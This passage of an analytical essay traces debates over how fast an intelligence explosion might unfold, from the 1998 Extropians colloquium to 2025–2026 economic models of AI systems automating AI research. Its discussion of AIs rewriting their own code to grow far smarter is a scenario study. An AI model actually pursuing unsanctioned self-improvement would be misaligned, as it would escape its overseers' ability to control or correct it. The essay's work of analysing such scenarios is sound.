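By Bostrom's measure this is a fast takeoff, because only the hundred hours count. In his second objection, More measured the time from the first superhuman mind to the transformation of the world, which makes this a slow change lasting thirty years. Vinge's 2005 definitions could support either measure. He described the transition as the development of an intellect beyond that of present-day humans, which suggests the hundred hours, but he also spoke of the "complete" transition, which could reasonably include the thirty years. For the machine, running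 at a million times human speed, the hundred hours would amount to about 11,400 years of thinking, roughly the time since people began to farm.

So two people could agree on every event in this history and still argue about whether the takeoff was hard. Something like this happened in the open discussion, where Finney focused on the speed of laboratory research and Hanson thought the economy set the pace. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He called the result "social shear", with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that economic growth had long worked this way, since there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

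In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of minds running on ever-faster computers. He asked what the *insiders*, who live in it, and the *outsiders*, who watch it from ordinary biological life, would notice. If everything inside sped up equally, the insiders would notice no acceleration in their own affairs, only that the outside world had slowed down. The outsiders would see the virtual society speed up, but it would soon become too fast for them to follow, and its messages might look like noise to them. So it is possible that neither group would experience an explosion.

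Suppose, for illustration, that the virtual society runs a thousand times faster than ours and doubles its knowledge every twenty years of its own time. Its members would see knowledge grow by about 3.5 percent a year, which nobody would call a singularity, but outsiders would see it double about once a week.

Vinge mostly described how the change would look to outsiders. He expected the old rules to vanish quickly "from the human point of view", and in 1998 he thought the speedup would have the "appearance" of being vertical "over the human phase". These descriptions leave open how it would look to the minds responsible for it. Mike Lorrey had suggested on the Extropians list that as people improved their own minds, they would see further ahead and still regard themselves as merely human, so the singularity would always lie in the future.

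Lorrey's argument works only if people's understanding keeps up with what they build. Hutter's inside view also depends on a strong assumption, that everything the insiders care about speeds up together. If they need a physical experiment that takes one day outside, they have to wait almost three years by their own clock. They would also notice if their minds became better as well as faster, because they would begin to solve problems they could not solve before.

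### Which figures had an argument behind them

Vinge's argument from faster simulations supports the claim that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't establish a timescale. Hanson made this complaint in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a list post of 7 September 1998. Even if faster processors meant faster progress, Vinge's timing wouldn't follow unless somebody said how much a given gain in speed would accelerate progress, and nobody had. Progress could become twice as fast or a million times as fast, and only the larger factor would fit the transition into a few days. Vinge's 2005 figure of a hundred hours had no calculation behind it either, so it is best read as meaning "too quick for anyone to respond".

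Yudkowsky claimed expertise in building minds but only a good amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology and quantum computing, and he relied on Drexler for the claim that very fast technology is possible. His estimate of one hour to one year depends on that technology, so it is a guess in an area where he said he was not an authority. The range is also very wide, with an upper end almost nine thousand times the lower.

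Yudkowsky's four-year figure is different because anyone can check the arithmetic. But when Hanson attacked it, Yudkowsky said he had meant it to introduce the idea of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He agreed that one of its assumptions, that the usual doubling time would continue forever, had no justification. He still thought the figure was too pessimistic in one way, because it ignored improvements in the quality of thought.

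More's reasons for expecting delay don't favor decades over centuries. Kurzweil and Hanson tied their figures to data. Kurzweil extended trends in computing, and Hanson derived his century and a half from a model of economic growth since 10,000 BC. But Hanson's figure concerns arrival, and Kurzweil's sixteen years is the gap between two forecast dates. Bostrom's ranges are categories rather than forecasts, though he argued separately that a slow takeoff was improbable, by comparing the effort that would go into improving a system with how hard it would be to improve.

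None of the short durations came from a calculation that its author was willing to defend as a forecast, and the long durations were no better as measurements of takeoff.

### How Vinge ranked the possibilities

On 15 September 1998, Vinge listed the outcomes he would bet on, from most to least probable, while remarking that betting was "really foolish now". Finney and colleagues include the list, which Hanson forwarded the next day:

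1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning that the superhuman intelligence arises from a great many small cooperating computers.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with a scenario he called *Metaman*.

Vinge left the fifth place blank. *Metaman*, a 1993 book by Gregory Stock, described humanity and its machines as a single global organism. Vinge thought this would probably bring a very "gentle" takeoff. It might even be too gentle to notice. Someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had told him that it had happened centuries ago.

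Vinge ranked a soft takeoff below no singularity at all. He apparently thought that if machines didn't take off abruptly, they would more likely fail to take off than do so gradually. But the list has no probabilities, so he could have given the top scenario an 80 percent chance or a 25 percent chance. It also mixes mechanisms with speeds. Intelligence amplification is near the bottom, but in the same post Vinge wrote that it might develop slowly and then become explosive, so it doesn't clearly count as a soft takeoff.

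His second place reflected a worry about software that he took seriously. In his reply to More, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). It holds that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system, *S*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

*S* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant.

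Under this rule, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. If hardware doubles every two years, it improves exponentially while software improves only linearly. Engineers would have very powerful machines without knowing how to make them think. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

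He suggested watching how programmers built very large systems. If they kept trying to specify every step and the systems kept collapsing, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to more biological methods and accepted some unpredictability in return for performance, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years "animals" might be the best description of the most powerful systems.

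## The argument that faster machines would speed up their own progress

Murphy's Counterpoint was Vinge's reason to suspect that faster hardware might achieve little. Yudkowsky's four-year figure came from the opposite idea, that faster hardware would make its own designers faster. He was putting this argument to the Extropians list by November 1996, and his essay *Staring into the Singularity* opens with it. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post, reproduces the opening lines. The reasoning goes like this:

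1. Computer speed doubles every two years.
2. It doubles because researchers work on it, so it really doubles every two years of work.
3. A mind that runs faster gets through more work in a calendar year. So computer speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers themselves experience time.
4. Suppose AIs with human ability take over the research. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and with it their own speed.
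5. Their next two subjective years last only one calendar year. The two after that last six months, then three months, then six weeks.

The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years. Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so the sum approaches four but never passes it. After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and a day and a half remains. After twenty they are a million times faster, and two minutes remain. Versions of the essay differ on when computers match the brain (2021 in the lines Papworth copied, about 2035 in those Hanson quoted in 1998), but the four years run from that point.

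The sum is correct, but the argument rests on three assumptions: that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, that research speeds up exactly as much as computers do, with nothing else holding it up, and that computers can keep getting faster without limit. The third is almost certainly false, but it matters least, because even a thousandfold gain in four years would be dramatic.

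Some readers rejected even the first line. Eugene Leitl, replying on the list in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, denied that computer power still doubled every two years. He wrote that the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He expected progress to come in jumps, with one when massively parallel machines became common, followed by a halt at the limits of the optical process that prints chips and a wait for nanotechnology.

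### Solomonoff's earlier model

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had published a similar argument eleven years earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen after someone built a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. In his argument, these machines become cheaper, so there are more of them, and they join the computer scientists whose work makes computing cheaper. The argument doesn't require the machines to think faster than people.

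Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The model has two equations:

*dc/dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that humans working alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the equations gives

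*dc/dt* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because of the *c*² term, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive *R*. When *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists together. Solomonoff calculated that the community would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.51. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget by 99 percent makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the later growth comes from falling prices.

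Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to about 100 million, and spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about eleven more years. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

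*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of these feedback loops, credits Solomonoff with the series of 2, 1 and 1/2 years. His essay does contain the first step, that doubling the community would cut the halving time from four years to two. But his dates, unlike Yudkowsky's, depend on spending. The figure of 4.62 years is close to four only by coincidence.

### Three kinds of growth

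Both arguments are versions of a more general equation. If *S* is now the speed of computers, *k* a positive constant, and *p* a measure of how strongly present speed feeds back into further improvement, then

*dS/dt* = *kS*<sup>*p*</sup>.

What happens depends on *p*:

- If *p* is greater than 1, *S* reaches infinity in a finite time, equal to 1/[*k*(*p* − 1)*S*<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*−1</sup>], where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the starting speed.
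- If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential. Every doubling takes as long as the last, and *S* is finite at every date.
- If *p* is less than 1, *S* still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *p* = 1/2 it eventually grows like the square of time, and with *p* = 0 it grows along a straight line.

The ordinary doubling of computer speed has *p* = 1. Yudkowsky's loop has *p* = 2, because doubling the researchers' speed also doubles the percentage rate of improvement. If the researchers benefit from every small gain immediately, the equation gives infinite speed after about 2.9 years. In Yudkowsky's version it takes four years, because they speed up only at the end of each doubling.

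A power of *S* is only one possible form of feedback. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an exchange between Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge about the alternatives. Moravec tried various formulas, many of which produced infinities. Kurzweil thought it hard to justify a power above 1. He proposed a milder feedback in which *S* is multiplied by its own logarithm. This gives double-exponential growth, where the growth rate grows exponentially but *S* never becomes infinite. Part of his reason was that infinite information seemed so unlikely. That is a poor reason to choose one equation over another, because a formula can describe decades of real growth accurately and fail only near the end. Sandberg compared such formulas to theories of gravity, which physicists still use although they contain infinities.

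Yudkowsky's first assumption, that every doubling takes the same work, is easy to relax. If each doubling needs *b* times as much work as the last, but the researchers are twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes *b*/2 times as long as the one before. If *b* is below 2, the times shrink and add up to 4/(2 − *b*) years.

| Work multiplier *b* | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity | Equivalent *p* |
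|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years | 4 years | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Never | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | Never | 0.4 |

Machine speed can still become infinite in a finite time even if research gets much harder. If each doubling of speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before (*b* = 1.5), the tenth takes 38 times as much work as the first, yet speed becomes infinite only four years later than in the original argument. At *b* = 2, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the growing speed, and progress continues at the same pace as when people did the research. At *b* = 3, progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster.

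Near the boundary, early observations would be little help in predicting whether the process reaches infinity. It does so after forty years with *b* = 1.9 and never with *b* = 2.1, but the first three doublings take 5.7 years in the first case and 6.3 in the second. Anyone measuring real research would have trouble telling these apart.

### Hanson's objections

In September 1998 Hanson called Yudkowsky's argument the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that he had seen. His post in the selection by Finney and colleagues shows that he couldn't tell whose thinking was supposed to set the doubling time, so he attacked two versions of the argument.

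In one version of the argument, the doubling time depends on humanity's total computing power, brains included. Hanson replied that the human population had grown enormously during the long period when computer hardware did not improve, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times. In the other version, the doubling time depends only on the people and machines working on hardware. It should then have fallen steeply over the previous half century as the field expanded. Hanson thought it hadn't, though he asked the list whether anyone had figures. He added that if the industry doubled its research staff the next year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve.

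This is good evidence against a simple rule that twice the research effort gives twice the rate of progress. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was talking about faster researchers and Hanson was counting people. A hundred people working on one problem duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. One person who thinks a hundred times faster doesn't have that difficulty. (Yudkowsky later made the same point himself, writing that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.)

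Hanson's other objection was that people make the easiest improvements first, so by the time researchers are smarter or faster, the remaining problems are harder. Sandberg's survey includes a severe version of this claim, Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. If so, exponentially growing budgets produce important discoveries only at a steady rate.

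In the terms of the table, the objection means that *b* is above 1, and the history of computing supports it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labor to keep it going. But *b* would have to reach 2 to prevent an explosion. If, for illustration, the industry needed 15 percent more researchers for each successive two-year doubling, *b* would be 1.15, and the series would sum to about 4.7 years instead of four. Hanson had a sound argument that progress would be slower than Yudkowsky's series, but he needed numbers that neither man had to show that it wouldn't explode.

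### Explosive or merely exponential

Hanson's second historical argument was against Vinge's claim that faster processors bring faster progress. Economic growth sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains. Over the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster and growth hardly changed. Finney answered that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to matter. Within a few decades, he argued, machines would account for most of the combined computing power of brains and machines. If their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a millionfold or more. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. But if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the result would be a doubling about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

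Yudkowsky had described past progress in computing as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. He concluded that the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument already existed and had produced ordinary exponential growth. He accepted that the next step was for computers to come up with the ideas as well, but he did not see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

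One answer is that the human part of the work limits how much progress can speed up, and that this limit disappears once machines do all the work. Suppose that computers do 21 months of the 24 months of work in each doubling, and people do the other three. Even with infinitely fast computers, each doubling would still take three months, so progress would become eight times faster but remain exponential. If machines took over the last three months as well, the doubling time could keep shrinking under this arithmetic.

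Yudkowsky gave a different answer in 1998. He gave up the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers, but still defended his illustration as a "least-case argument". He wrote that once machines could influence the speed of progress, people could no longer judge that speed by the human record, because positive feedback tends to push things to "unreasonable" extremes. This doesn't answer Sullivan, because positive feedback can also produce ordinary exponential growth, as it does in a savings account that pays 5 percent compound interest.

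Yudkowsky dealt with the point properly ten years later, during the debate with Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he imagined a friend who hears about compound interest, buys a single $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays each year. The bond raises the friend's income once, but because he spends the interest, his income doesn't keep growing. Yudkowsky thought chip engineers with computers on their desks were in much the same position. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using only computers from 1998, or using computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but could not study the designs. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen in the first case and seventeen in the second.

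Then he supposed that the engineers were uploads running on the chips they designed, along with everybody else in the economy, and that robots gave them hands and eyes that sped up at the same rate. If *y* is the subjective time that has passed, and chip speed is exponential in *y*, then

*dy/dt* = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>,

which has the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*) and becomes infinite at time *C*. Moravec had already explored the same equation. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times faster by the outside clock. A stall in chip technology would also matter less to outsiders. If the uploads were running a thousand times faster than people when they hit a problem that took them ten years to solve, the rest of the world would wait less than four days. So the jumps and halts that Leitl expected wouldn't necessarily prevent a runaway, provided that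 the researchers could eventually get past them by working faster.

The contrast between engineers who use computers and engineers whose minds run on them is the best answer to Sullivan in the early debate, but its empirical part is a guess. Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did. Sullivan had guessed the other way in 1998, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post insisted that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost.

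The other half is deliberately unrealistic. Yudkowsky called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and complained that it left out what interested him most, minds that become better as well as faster. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and wrote that it omitted the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. He also knew of loops in which each factor encourages the next but growth doesn't accelerate.

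### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to the history of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve has roughly the form

*N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*),

where *N* is the population, *C* a constant and *T* the date of the infinity. This is the solution of the general growth equation with *p* = 2, so it has the same shape as Yudkowsky's loop in its continuous version. There was a mechanism behind it too. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population has ideas faster still. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was*, an essay on the episode, illustrates the pattern with an imaginary population that doubles after a thousand years, then after 500, 250 and 125. Those intervals are Yudkowsky's series with a thousand years in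 place of two.

The essay describes the exact day as mostly a joke, since the equations weren't that precise and von Foerster knew the population couldn't become infinite. But the equations fit past data well, and Sandberg lists several later studies that also found a good fit. The fit failed from about 1970. A curve of this form that passes through three billion people in 1960 gives about 29 billion for 2020, when the actual population was just under eight billion.

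Human populations can't double arbitrarily fast, because children take time to grow up. Well before populations reached that limit, many families chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. The formula left out both effects, which mattered little for most of history.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies a similar limit to AI. It defines the *generation time* as the time it takes to complete one round of the feedback loop, for example to design, train and deploy a better system. If this time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so a runaway to infinity is impossible no matter how much each round achieves. Such a runaway requires generation times that shrink toward zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, as they do in Yudkowsky's series.

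Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If no doubling of computer speed can take less than a month, Yudkowsky's first five doublings still take just under four years, and speed then doubles every month, a four-thousandfold gain each year. If the minimum is a year, the doubling time only falls from two years to one. According to the paper, the minimum probably differs greatly from one kind of improvement to another. A successor to today's chip-printing technology might take decades and a better method of training a model might take months, while an AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes a system better, so their gains would probably run out soon if the slower ones stopped.

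Von Foerster's curve also shows how a trend can impress people just before it ends. In the 1998 colloquium, Alexander Chislenko remarked that people tend to choose whichever trend is about to peak. In 1960 that trend was population. A trend that is about to reach Sandberg's Inflexion Point will look like the best evidence for a singularity. Sandberg added that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to look for a curve that contains one. His most extreme example is Gerald Hawkins's formula, based on five data points, for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought. Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter as long as the one before, and the dates converge on 2053.

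Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on fitting a curve to the past, so none of this refutes it. But he did extrapolate the doubling of computer speed from past data to conditions that no data covered, and von Foerster's formula failed when it was extrapolated by ten years.

### Measuring the returns to AI research

Recent writers have mostly replaced the speed of chips with the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a system gets from a given amount of computing. Better software can run on existing chips, so this loop need not wait for new factories. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a common model, which starts from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

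*dA/dt* = *δL*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>.

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labor, and *δ* is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. *λ* and *β* correspond closely to Hanson's objections. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. If *β* is above zero, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

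Once AIs do the research, the amount of labor equals the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, or *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the equation gives *A* an exponent of 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Researchers often express this condition with a single number, *r*, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The threshold is *r* = 1, which corresponds to *b* = 2 in the earlier table.

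In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used past data on how research effort had improved AI algorithms to argue that *r* may well be high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires expensive experiments, but they thought there were possible ways around both sources of delay.

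*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson, gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Davidson presents these figures as guesses. They describe a large but limited burst, far short of computing power that goes to infinity.

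The estimates of *r* are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives values for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range of estimates includes values on both sides of that threshold, and small differences near it separate a runaway from a slowdown. The data are also weak, because calculating *r* requires measures of how much research went in and how much progress came out, and both are very imperfect.

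In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give a modern form of the claim that easy gains come first. They start from an observation they attribute to several researchers, that AI agents now contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent that helps to optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it speeds up the harvest once and leaves the rest to people. In Yudkowsky's terms, that would be a single bond. The comparison to a single bond would not fit a robot that could use its earnings to grow taller and reach higher branches.

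Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examined the loop more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy, so the economists study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or the computing power used for training. They draw each model as a diagram of quantities that affect one another and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. They derive the condition for acceleration from these elasticities. Full automation of AI research isn't sufficient by itself, although some writers have treated it as sufficient.

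Two of the economists summarized the results in a note published in July by METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. They think the most uncertain link is how much more capable models would speed up the improvement of algorithms. Yudkowsky had assumed the corresponding figure for hardware in 1996, when he supposed that research would speed up exactly as much as computers did. The note lists several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, and the possibility that AI becomes good at research but not equally good at other things. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call the paper's suggested parameter values a "very loose" calibration and a first draft, and they ask AI companies to publish more of the data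 that would improve it.

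## Whether human-level AI would quickly make itself far smarter

The models of accelerating research mostly represent a researcher's ability as a single number, but Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which is only faster thinking, from strong superhumanity, which is better thinking.

Once a human-level AI existed, weak superhumanity would take little more than a faster computer to run the same program. Whether strong superhumanity would follow is harder to judge. People study how minds work and design computers, so a human-like mind running a million times faster might work out how to build a better one. Vinge's example of a dog thinking for a thousand years doesn't settle the question, because dogs don't do such work.

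### More's objection

In his comment for the 1998 colloquium, Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly make itself far smarter. He accepted that such AI would come, and that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily. But the world already contained billions of human-level minds, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise human intelligence to a higher level. More saw no reason why AIs of the same intelligence should do better. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide a research problem among themselves. He thought people lacked fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that a fast mind with a human's limited imagination would lack them too. He expected "impressively swift improvements" if millions of such minds worked together, but no radical break.

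Hanson offered similar evidence in his comment. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise had not accelerated. Students learn how to learn, yet extra years of schooling eventually add less and less. Factory workers also improve more slowly the longer they do a job.

More's argument is weaker than it looks, because people have studied the brain scientifically for only roughly 150 years. A mind running a million times faster would live through that much time in under an hour and a half, although experiments would still take as long as they do now. Hanson's learners also couldn't change the design of their own brains. A student who learns to study better still has the same neurons, whereas an AI could in principle read and rewrite its own program.

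### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky called More's objection the best in the colloquium, because it concerned cognitive science and so had an answer. In *Singularity Analysis* he argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human level. It would combine human-like conscious thought with a computer's very fast calculation, which he called "the AI Advantage". He imagined merging Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him the year before. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and know the answer a fraction of a second later, after considering a million moves.

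Yudkowsky expected the gain in programming to be even larger. People can rotate a solid object in their heads without knowing any geometry, because they have a visual cortex. They have no equivalent for computer code, so they have to reason through it. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program as directly as people perceive shapes. It could therefore write better programs than its own programmers, including a better version of itself.

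This is a good reply to the claim that human-level AIs would be no better at the job than human cognitive scientists. It works only if the AI really has all the human abilities, though. An early AI might be far better than people at calculation and far worse at forming new ideas, and come out at about a human's standard overall. Yudkowsky recognized this, and he went on to analyze how an AI's intelligence would change over time. He used three quantities:

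- *Power* is the computing power available to the AI. In the short term it is fixed, or has a ceiling, even if the ceiling is the whole Internet.
- *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the AI's program gets out of a given amount of power.
- *Intelligence* depends on power and efficiency together. A more intelligent AI can also improve its own code, which raises its efficiency.

An AI that becomes a little smarter can make itself a little more efficient, which makes it smarter again. If each gain is much smaller than the one before, the process soon stops, and Yudkowsky called such a stop a *bottleneck*. At what he called the *Transcend Point*, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain large enough to keep the process going. Later, at the *Singularity Point*, the AI becomes able to design better hardware as well, so its power begins to rise along with its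 efficiency.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall before it reached human level. At first it would speed up parts of itself, such as its methods of searching through possibilities, until it ran out of such improvements. To go further it would have to understand its *architecture*, meaning what its various abilities are and how they fit together. A stalled AI might still manage this by, for example, running ten times slower in order to search ten times more widely. Once it understood its architecture it could write entirely new abilities, and Yudkowsky thought it would then "go all the way". He therefore forecast a stall followed by a sharp rise, which would begin below human level and stop only when the AI was clever enough to develop very fast technology. The AI would pass human level quickly, so it would not be More's equal for long. Yudkowsky described the claim that architecture would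 be the last bottleneck as "just a guess".

Computing power might matter as much as design, and Yudkowsky worked through two cases. In the first, the seed AI is so clumsily written that it needs a hundred times the power of a human brain to produce something barely conscious. If it then becomes as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence takes up only 1 percent of its computers, leaving 99 percent for further growth. In the second, human programmers are more efficient than the process that wires the brain, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It then has no spare computing power and might remain at about human level for years, through two or three doublings of hardware. Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten years but gave no calculation. More estimated that large gains in intelligence would take years at least, so the two men's estimates overlap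 in this second case.

Yudkowsky went further and wrote several times that More could be right, because nearly all human beings have about the same level of intelligence. Evolution may have stopped there by coincidence, but that level may also be a bottleneck for every kind of mind. If so, "the same place as all the other sentients" would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop. He found this especially awkward because he had proposed "Algernon's Law", the idea that any simple way to make people much smarter probably has a serious drawback, since otherwise evolution would have adopted it.

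He answered that genes, not human intelligence, direct the process that wires a brain's neurons together, and that human intelligence doesn't improve that process. The common human level therefore shows where the process got stuck, and an AI that worked on its own design might get stuck somewhere else or not at all. He added that brain size is limited by energy, because brains use about a fifth of the body's supply. This is the strongest part of the reply. The weakest is his claim that giving more neurons to a particular ability is an easy way to raise human intelligence. His evidence for it was something he had "personally witnessed" and could not formally prove.

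Yudkowsky defended this way of arguing during the colloquium, in a list post of 11 September titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. He wrote that people could debate how a specific AI would develop, or they could go on "battling analogies", which would never resolve anything. Hanson replied an hour later that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant, and that his analysis was so opaque that people spent more time trying to understand his concept of the singularity than Vinge's. Yudkowsky was right about what would settle the question. But because nobody had built a seed AI, he could only describe the curve relating intelligence to efficiency, without putting numbers on it.

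### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, removed the details of any particular design and asked what an intelligence explosion needs in general. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

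1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step of his argument also applies only if there are no *defeaters*, which he defined as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a decision by people or machines not to continue. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

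For premise 1, he argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers, who have foresight, could do it faster. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Having a baby makes a human-level mind, but people can't easily improve the process to produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter. Programming is extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program, and machine learning and artificial evolution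 probably are too. This answers More's objection better than Yudkowsky's imaginary organs do. Human researchers have not raised human intelligence because nobody has an extendible method of making humans, whereas the people who built the first human-level AI would probably have one for making AIs.

The third premise is Good's old argument, and it depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI that is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that AI can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the latest machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as its human designers. But the thesis might be false. Chalmers gave the example of gains that halve with each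 generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. The machines would then never be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people.

The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gains shrink with each generation. Chalmers thought they might well grow, because even small differences between people can have large results. He pointed out that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked with other people's ideas, and we can learn little about the difference between one generation of machines and the next by comparing two people. It is also hard to say what "10 percent more intelligent" means. Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He wanted a scale that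 fits people's ordinary judgments, but no such scale yet extends to minds far beyond human ones.

Chalmers tried to avoid this problem by considering specific abilities instead of intelligence. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability might explode, however intelligence is defined. But most people care about such an explosion only if other abilities, such as doing science, improve with it. Chalmers called it a substantive open question whether they would.

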